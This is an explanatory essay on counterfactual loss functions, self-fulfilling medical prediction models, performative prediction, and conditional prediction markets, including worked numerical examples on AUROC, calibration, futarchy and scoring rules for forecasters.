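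Koch and colleagues respond that the payoff is absurd for roulette but could make sense elsewhere. They replace the guns with release and cash bail, and death with rearrest. One-sixth of arrestees would be rearrested if released and one-seventh if given cash bail. If these two outcomes are independent, cash bail prevents rearrest for 14 per cent of people and causes it for 12 per cent. A judge might reasonably decide that such a small net gain does not justify the harm the court would cause.

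The bail version makes the motive easier to understand, but independence is as doubtful here as it was for detention and crime. If people who would offend if released are also more likely than others to offend under cash bail, then cash bail causes rearrest for fewer than 12 per cent, which weakens the case against it.

Gelman and Mikhaeil proposed a different remedy, applying the payoff to each option's probability of survival instead of to fixed outcomes. The seven-chamber gun has the higher probability, so it earns half a point and the other gun earns nothing. Koch and colleagues object that there is more than one way to do this. With survival coded as 1 and death as 0, let a₀ and a₁ be the outcomes with six and seven chambers. The seven-chamber gun's advantage can be written as 0.5(1 − a₀)a₁ − a₀(1 − a₁), which matches the original payoff in every row of the table. Putting in the survival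 probabilities of 5/6 and 6/7 gives −1/21 again. The proposal therefore gives no definite answer until someone chooses a formula, and a payoff table does not determine which one to use.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Amit Sawant and Mats Stensrud (2026) argued that counterfactual rules can be intransitive, meaning they can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Their example, as Koch and colleagues describe it, has three treatments and health scores from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

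| Drug | Score |
|---|---|
| F | 1 for one-sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| G | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the other half |
| H | 3 for five-sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

Suppose a doctor compares two drugs at a time and prefers the one on which more patients would score better. Patients do better on F than on G only if they would score 4 on F and 2 on G, and at most half of all patients would. G is therefore at least as good as F by this rule. By similar reasoning, the doctor prefers F to H, and H is at least as good as G, however the scores are related within patients. If the scores are independent, all three preferences are strict: 58 per cent of patients do better on G than on F, 69 per cent do better on F than on H, and 58 per cent do better on H than on G. A patient who followed this rule and paid a little for each improvement could switch from F to G to H and back to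 F, and would then have less money.

Koch and colleagues apply John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical axioms about preferences between gambles to gambles over the decision together with all the potential outcomes. The axioms require that a person can compare any two gambles, that preferences do not go in circles, that mixing both gambles with the same third gamble preserves their order, and that small enough changes in probability do not reverse a preference. Koch and colleagues prove that a person's preferences between these gambles satisfy the axioms exactly when the person maximises the expected value of some counterfactual utility, which is a loss with the sign reversed.

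On this view, "taking G when the alternative was F" differs from "taking G when the alternative was H", so the three choices do not form a circle. Koch and colleagues accept that a circle can appear if we describe the choices only by the scores patients actually get. They also show that pairwise comparisons are certain to avoid circles only if the utility is a standard one plus a term that doesn't depend on the choice.

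A doctor can avoid the circle by evaluating all three drugs together with a single loss. The ranking of two drugs may then depend on the third, just as the ranking of release and detention depended on how well supervision worked. It is debatable whether this is a fault. It seems reasonable to regret a detention more when supervision would have been enough, but it is harder to see why a patient choosing between F and G should care about H.

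Koch and colleagues also point to evidence that people care about outcomes they missed. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Most also preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. No utility based only on the money received can explain both choices, because the probabilities in the second pair are those in the first divided by four. A utility that includes regret can explain them. Including regret helps to predict how people choose, but that doesn't show that a hospital should choose the same way.

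### Where the disagreement is about values

Dawid and Senn are right that when a treatment is free, the standard rule saves the most lives. The theorem of Koch and colleagues does not contradict this, since it shows that someone can have consistent preferences and still accept more deaths overall in order to cause fewer. Neither result settles whether a caused death should count for more than other deaths.

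Koch and colleagues think statisticians should leave that judgement to the people responsible for the decision and help them find the best rule for the values they choose. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how a rule that leads to fewer recoveries could be ethical. The answer may differ between medicine and the courts. A patient who does not know their own stratum has good reason to want the lower chance of death, whatever the cause. An arrestee has not agreed to be detained for other people's safety, so the harm that detention causes may deserve extra weight. A standard loss can already penalise every detention heavily, so a counterfactual loss is needed only if the penalty should depend on what the person would have done if released.

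An analyst can at least work out when the disagreement affects a decision. In Dawid and Senn's example, the treatment benefits at most 49 per cent of patients and harms at most 21 per cent, and the share it benefits always exceeds the share it harms by 28 points. Even if it harms the full 21 per cent, treatment remains the better choice unless causing a bad outcome is more than 49/21, or about 2.3, times as bad as failing to prevent one. A doctor who considers it twice as bad should therefore treat. For a doctor who considers it four times as bad, the answer depends on whether the treatment harms more than about 9 per cent of patients, which the analyst cannot learn from the recovery rates alone.

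## When a forecast steers the decision it is about

Choosing between options requires a forecast of the outcome under each one. Hospitals often have only one forecast per patient, from a model of how patients fared under earlier treatment decisions. If doctors act on that forecast, the model can harm patients and still appear accurate.

### A harmful model that passes its checks

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hospital that offers radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer people. The hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops offering them radiotherapy,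 even though their tumours respond to it better than slow-growing ones do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital has 100 patients of each kind and used to treat them all.

| Six-month survival | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model (everyone treated) | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| After the model (only slow-growing treated) | 60% | 20% | 40% |

In this example, radiotherapy does not help patients with slow-growing tumours. The hospital keeps treating these patients and stops treating the ones who would benefit, so 20 more people die.

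Meanwhile, the model's AUROC, the usual measure of how well it ranks patients, goes up. Because this model gives only two scores, its AUROC is the average of the share of deaths it flagged as high-risk and the share of survivors it did not flag. Before the change, 60 of the 100 deaths were among patients with fast-growing tumours and 60 of the 100 survivors had slow-growing ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.60. Afterwards, the shares are 80 of 120 deaths and 60 of 80 survivors, which gives 0.71. The AUROC rose because the hospital's change caused more deaths among patients with fast-growing tumours, who already had the higher death rate, and so widened the gap between the two groups.

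Reversing the same numbers shows how a model that helps patients can appear to fail. Suppose the hospital had treated nobody and now uses the model to give radiotherapy to the high-risk patients. Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours rises from 20 to 40 per cent, but the AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might withdraw it, and 20 more of these 200 patients would then die.

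Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version for two groups of patients. It applies when a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one now treats only one of the groups. A change in AUROC then indicates harm or benefit, but which one a rise or fall indicates depends on what the hospital did before and which group it treats now.

| Earlier practice | New rule | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
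|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | Treat high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everybody | Treat high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat nobody | Treat low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everybody | Treat low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

This result holds however accurate the model was on the old records, so even an excellent validation study offers no protection. The problem can also arise with ordinary treatments. In calculations across a range of plausible effects, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC, and harm also occurred when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. The table is a guide to what could be happening in a real hospital rather than a test, because hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one and their patients change for other reasons.

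Doctors use forecasts in this way. Prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are meant to prevent over-treatment of patients with poor prospects. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example from intensive care involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs have failed. A hospital might deny ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is under 10 per cent, including people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Survival among these transplant patients may then fall because they no longer get ECMO. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital will not find out, because it has no recent records of such patients on the machine.

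### Calibration before and after

A calibration check would have revealed the radiotherapy model's error. The model predicted that 60 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours would die, and 80 per cent did. But van Amsterdam and colleagues show that passing this check is not a good sign either.

Let m₀(X) and m₁(X) again be the risks without and with treatment. For each kind of patient,

new risk − old risk = (new share treated − old share treated) · (m₁(X) − m₀(X))

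The model's score equals the old risk if it was calibrated on the old records, and the new risk if it is still calibrated after doctors start using it. If both hold, the left-hand side is zero, so one of the factors on the right must be zero. Either doctors treat these patients as before, or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. The researchers conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions.

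A model that stays calibrated can still be useful when treatment has drawbacks of its own. If the hospital had withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 60 and 40 per cent. The model would have remained perfectly calibrated, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects. The proof also assumes only two groups, each with its own score. When many kinds of patients share a score, a new rule could help some and harm others while the average outcome stays the same.

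### What to monitor instead

To find out whether a model helps, a hospital has to track treatment decisions and patients' outcomes separately for the groups whose treatment is likely to change. In the radiotherapy example, counting deaths among patients with fast-growing tumours would have revealed the harm. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) makes the same case for automated decision systems, and adds that a forecast can affect both the final outcome and how fairly an institution follows its own procedures.

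Comparing outcomes before and after a model's launch can mislead, because a hospital may change other policies in the same month or its patients' survival may already have been improving. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a trial that randomly gives some care-givers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other care-givers' patients. They criticise American and European drug regulators, whose documents on medical AI recommend monitoring after launch but concentrate on predictive performance.

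Retraining the model on recent data, a common response to falling accuracy, can make things worse. The retrained radiotherapy model would predict an 80 per cent risk of death for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the records would match that prediction. Doctors might take this as proof that treating these patients would have been futile.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises this worry about systems that learn from the results of their own decisions. It suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. But those patients may be unusual. If doctors kept treating them because they looked stronger than their records indicated, a model trained on their cases would overestimate other patients' chances.

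*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes forecasts that change the outcome from forecasts that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies, they cannot tell from the record whether treatment would have saved the patient (a preventable case) or the patient would have died anyway (an always case). Doctors who see only such deaths therefore cannot learn that their forecasts were too pessimistic.

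### Stable forecasts and good forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem in their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*, which studies models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research that followed. In one of its examples, a bank predicts who will default and charges high-risk customers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Customers may also change their payment habits to get a better score, which weakens the link between those habits and default.

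Let θ stand for a model and 𝒟(θ) for the data that arise once people use it. The theory defines two goals:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would predict the data 𝒟(θ) better. Retraining it on the data it helped to create would leave it as it is.
- A model is performatively optimal if its error on its own data 𝒟(θ) is at least as small as any other model's error on the data which that other model would create.

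Outcome performativity is the narrower case in which a forecast about a person changes that person's outcome but not their characteristics. If D(f) is the decision that follows a forecast f, the recorded outcome is Y = Y(D(f)). School dropout warnings and the radiotherapy model are both examples.

Neither kind of goal guarantees good results for patients. Suppose doctors give radiotherapy to a patient with a fast-growing tumour only if the predicted risk of death is below 70 per cent. Two forecasts are then self-fulfilling:

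| Predicted risk of death | Decision | Actual risk of death | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Treat | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | Do not treat | 80% | 0.16 |

Both forecasts are exactly right and stable. The second leads to 20 more deaths per 100 patients, but it is performatively optimal. For an event with probability p, the squared error of a correct forecast averages p(1 − p), which shrinks as p moves away from one half, so deaths are easier to predict when nearly everyone dies. "Optimal" here refers only to accuracy, so an institution that cares about survival has to include survival in what it optimises.

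Other forecasts prompt actions that make them wrong. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, use the example of hospital readmission, where a high-risk forecast prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. Suppose that 60 per cent of a group would return without follow-up and 20 per cent with it, and that the hospital follows up anyone whose predicted risk is above 50 per cent. A forecast of 60 per cent leads to follow-up, and only 20 per cent return. The hospital retrains the model, which now predicts 20 per cent, so staff stop following up and 60 per cent return. Retraining could go on like this forever, because no forecast matches the readmission rate it leads to.

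The forecast with the smallest squared error in this example is 50 per cent. It is wrong, because it does not prompt follow-up and 60 per cent of the patients return. A model can therefore be performatively optimal without being stable. The radiotherapy example showed the reverse, since its 60 per cent forecast was stable but not optimal. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that repeated retraining does reach a stable model if the error measure and the world's response to the model are smooth enough, and that this model is close to optimal under certain conditions. This result does not cover cases where doctors suddenly change their decision at a cut-off, because that response is not smooth.

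### Testing whether a forecast changes outcomes

An institution first needs to know whether its forecasts affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes assigning forecasts at random while the institution is still collecting data, before it trains a model. Half the cases get a forecast of "yes" and half get "no", whatever their characteristics. If the outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the forecasts must have caused the difference. Comparing people with high and low ordinary forecasts would not show this, because a forecaster gives high forecasts to people who were already in danger.

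Let q₁ and q₀ be the rates of the bad outcome after a "yes" and after a "no", and let s = q₁ + q₀. For the usual 5 per cent significance level, their estimate of the number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.84 · (2s − s²) / [2(q₁ − q₀)²]

If the rates are 80 and 60 per cent, as for patients with fast-growing tumours, N is about 40 cases per group. It rises to about 190 for rates of 50 and 40 per cent, and to more than 19,000 for rates of 50 and 49 per cent. At these sample sizes, the expected difference only just reaches significance, so a test would detect the effect about half the time. An institution would need roughly twice as many cases for the conventional 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

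Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for settings in which an institution cannot collect enough cases to detect a forecast's effect. In a small clinic, forecasts could change the outcome of one case in 100 for years without the clinic detecting it. The test also assumes that forecasts affect everybody similarly. If a "yes" forecast saves some patients and leads doctors to give up on others, the two effects can cancel out and the test will detect no effect.

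A larger obstacle is that a hospital can hardly tell doctors at random that their patients are about to die. It could instead randomise whether the decision-maker sees a genuine forecast, as Dane County did. This design gives nobody a false forecast, and it measures the effect of having the forecast, which is usually what the hospital wants to know.

### One forecast for each decision

The readmission forecast never settled on a value because it gave a single number for an outcome that depended on the hospital's response. A forecast of 60 per cent without follow-up and 20 per cent with it would be correct whatever the hospital did. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) develops this idea. In its stylised example, policy-makers impose social distancing if a forecaster puts the chance of many Covid-19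 cases above one half. The outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. Any single-number forecast is then wrong, but the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it.

A conditional forecast has this advantage only if it affects the outcome solely through the decision and nothing else links the forecast to the outcome once the decision is known. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables can influence which, this condition is also necessary to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. The condition could fail for the Covid forecast if people read the news and stayed at home whatever the government did.

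Even a correct conditional forecast may mislead a decision-maker. It gives E[Y | D = d], how often the bad outcome occurs in cases where the decision-maker chooses d. To choose between options, the decision-maker needs E[Y(d)], how often it would occur if they chose d in every case. The two differ when the decision-maker has relevant information that the forecaster lacks, which confounds the comparison.

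### Betting on the results of a decision

This difference has caused a long argument about prediction markets. Traders in these markets buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests that they think the event has about a 30 per cent chance. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to advise on decisions. Each option has its own contract, and the market cancels and refunds all trades on any option the decision-maker doesn't choose. Open Philanthropy (2014) records Hanson's example of an aid organisation that uses a market to estimate how much each of several projects would reduce deaths. Hanson calls the application of this idea to government futarchy, in which voters decide what to aim for and market prices determine which policies to adopt to achieve it.

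Suppose a company's board is deciding whether to replace its chief executive (D = 1). The bad outcome is a loss next year. The company is equally likely to be healthy or in trouble, and the board has seen private accounts that show which. Traders know every figure in the table, all of which are invented for this example, but not the company's condition.

| | Healthy | In trouble | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
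| Chance of a loss if the executive stays | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of a loss if the board replaces the executive | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Chance that the board replaces the executive | 10% | 90% | 50% |

Replacing the executive helps in either condition, and lowers the average risk from 50 to 35 per cent. But if the board does replace the executive, the company is probably in trouble. The price of a contract that pays $1 for a loss after a replacement is therefore

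0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 55 cents

and the price of the contract for the executive staying is

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26 cents

Replacing the executive lowers the risk by 15 percentage points, but someone who read these prices as effects would conclude that it raises the risk by 29 percentage points. The traders have made no mistake, because anyone who sold the replacement contract for 35 cents would lose 20 cents on average each time the trade went ahead.

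In his slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson writes that these markets estimate E(O|D), the expected outcome given the decision, and lists "decision selection bias" as a potential problem. The 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* argued that this bias could lead a society run by futarchy to make the wrong choice. The blogger Dynomight made the same argument in 2025 in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, comparing market prices with a confounded finding about vitamin D. People with high levels are only about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk only a little, if at all. Dynomight would still like to see more conditional markets, as long as people treat their prices like any other observational statistics.

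Philosophers had drawn the same distinction decades earlier. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), Allan Gibbard and William Harper compared two rules for evaluating an act. The first weights each result by its probability given the act, and the second by the probability that it would occur if the person acted. In their example, King Solomon learns that kings without charisma tend both to act unjustly and to face revolts, although the unjust acts do not cause the revolts. If Solomon acted unjustly, that would be evidence that a revolt was more likely, but refraining would not make him any safer. The first rule uses E[Y | D = d] and the second uses E[Y(d)]. Decision theorists now call them evidential and causal, the terms used in the title of the post *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal*.

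### Hanson's replies

Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, answers that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information missing from the prices. One remedy is to let people with inside information trade. If the board's accountants could bet, the prices would move to 60 and 80 cents for a company in trouble, and to 10 and 20 for a healthy one. The market would favour replacement in both cases. This remedy depends on insiders wanting to trade on what they know, and it may tempt board members to bet first and then choose whichever option makes their bets pay.

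Another remedy is to make some decisions at random. The board could roll two dice and, if both show one, toss a coin to decide whether to replace the executive. Contracts that count only in this case would be priced correctly, at 35 and 50 cents, because the coin toss doesn't depend on the company's condition. If the contracts counted every time, randomising one decision in 36 would not be enough, since it would lower the price of the replacement contract only from 55 cents to 54.4. But when the contracts count only after a coin toss, each one counts on average once in 72 decisions, so traders have little reason to research it carefully.

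Hanson prefers to let the market decide directly, so that nobody's private information affects the choice. Dynomight replies that prices can still change between a trade and the decision as traders learn more. For example, a market might offer contracts on two coins, each paying $1 if its coin lands heads. When trading ends, the organiser tosses the coin with the higher price and cancels all bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41 per cent chance of being one that always lands tails. If other traders might find out which kind B is before trading ends, a contract on it is a bargain, because if B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund.

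Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction-market site Manifold, actually ran this market and announced that the truth about coin B would come out 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon bid coin B up to 90 per cent. The post accepts that this market was flawed but compares the flaw to gerrymandering, arguing that designers can guard against such dangers without giving up on the system. It also describes a market used to choose moves in rock-paper-scissors, which beat a human opponent four games to three. That is very weak evidence, since random moves would win such a match half the time.

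Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* attributes the bias in the coin market to the order of events: traders set a price, new information arrives, and then somebody decides. The early price of coin B was misleading, but the closing price was not. An organiser who waited for the close would toss B if it was a heads coin and A otherwise, and would get heads with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84 per cent.

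Dynomight's second version is harder to answer, because the market may close before the truth comes out. On each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading ends at once and a 1 in 30 chance that everyone learns about coin B. Closure and disclosure are equally likely to come first. If the market tosses B whenever it closes early, a contract on B has a fair price of

0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 74 cents

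The numerator is the chance that the contract pays $1, and the denominator is the chance that the bet goes ahead. At 74 cents, B beats A, so an early close leads to the slightly worse coin. By the same formula, B would still beat A if its chance of being a heads coin were only 43 per cent. The error would then lower the chance of heads by 17 percentage points.

Hanson accepts that acting on such prices would be a mistake, and suggests splitting the choice into steps. Just before each possible decision time, a new market would compare coin A, coin B, and waiting, so no information could arrive between the price and the decision. This works if the organiser knows when a decision is possible and can run a market each time, which may be easier for a board with a fixed calendar than for a government in a crisis.

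### Forecasters who choose which forecast is tested

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that a forecaster may gain by lying even when the decision-maker has no hidden information. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever seems less likely to lose money. A market pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast, but only for the option the company chooses.

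| Chance of a loss | Solar | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Current forecast | 33% | 60% |
| Last expert's belief | 67% | 60% |

If the expert is honest, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because they agreed with the wind forecast. If the expert instead claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company invests in solar, and the expert earns a reward for correcting the solar forecast. Under the example's scoring rule, moving a forecast from q to the true probability p earns 2(p − q)² on average, which is 0.22 here. The company ends up with the worse investment, and nobody ever tests the lie about wind because the company didn't invest in it.

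A single forecaster paid only for accuracy has a similar motive to steer the decision towards whatever is easiest to predict. In the radiotherapy example, a correct forecast had a smaller error when the patients went untreated. Dynomight proves that no payment scheme can fix this kind of problem if the market always cancels bets below a certain price. Two traders may agree about everything that happens when bets go ahead but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Any scheme pays them the same, so it cannot reward the one who is right.

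Chen and colleagues show that a decision market can reward honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker divides the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it, the same inverse weighting that analysts use to correct for missing outcomes. If the company picks solar with probability 0.01, it multiplies the score for solar by 100. The expected reward for correcting the solar forecast is 0.01 × 100 × 0.22 = 0.22, the same as if the company were certain to test solar. Lying about wind now lowers the expert's expected reward by 2(1 − 0.6)², or 0.32, so the expert does better by being honest.

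They compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked are worth proportionally more.

The chance of taking the worse option can be very small but not zero, and a hospital might refuse even a 1 per cent chance of giving a patient a treatment it believes to be worse. Small chances also lead to rare but enormous payments. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run such a market with ordinary trading instead of scores. Traders' average payment is the same as with scores, though the spread of payments may differ. If the decision-maker really does leave the choice to the random draw, the draw also prevents private information from affecting the decision, so the conditional forecasts are also forecasts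 of E[Y(d)].

### Paying for outcomes or for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues looked for ways to pay forecasters that don't require decisions to be made at random. They prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot guarantee correct forecasts in general, even when the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each option, because there is always a possible decision-maker who would respond to honest forecasts by choosing the option that is harder to predict.

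If the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, paying the forecaster a share of the result removes the incentive to steer the decision towards a worse option. For example, a hospital could pay the forecaster $1 for each patient who survives, so a forecaster who steers the doctor to the worse treatment would earn less. To reward accuracy as well, the hospital can add a small bonus. If one treatment always saves at least 20 more patients in 100 than the other, a bonus of at most 20 cents per patient is never large enough to make steering worthwhile. The bonus gives the forecaster a reason to be accurate about the chosen treatment, but the forecast for the rejected treatment only has to be worse.

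The other solution is to subtract the part of the error that nobody could avoid. If a fraction p of patients die, the average squared error of a forecast f is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), and the hospital charges the forecaster only for the first term. It does not know p, but it can estimate that term without bias from the share p̂ who died among n patients with the same decision:

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

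The forecaster no longer gains by making outcomes predictable. In the radiotherapy example, the forecasts of 60 and 80 per cent would both have an expected charge of zero. The forecaster then has no reason to prefer either one, even though one leads to more deaths. A hospital that wants its forecasters to prefer the forecast that leads to fewer deaths has to pay them for patients' survival.
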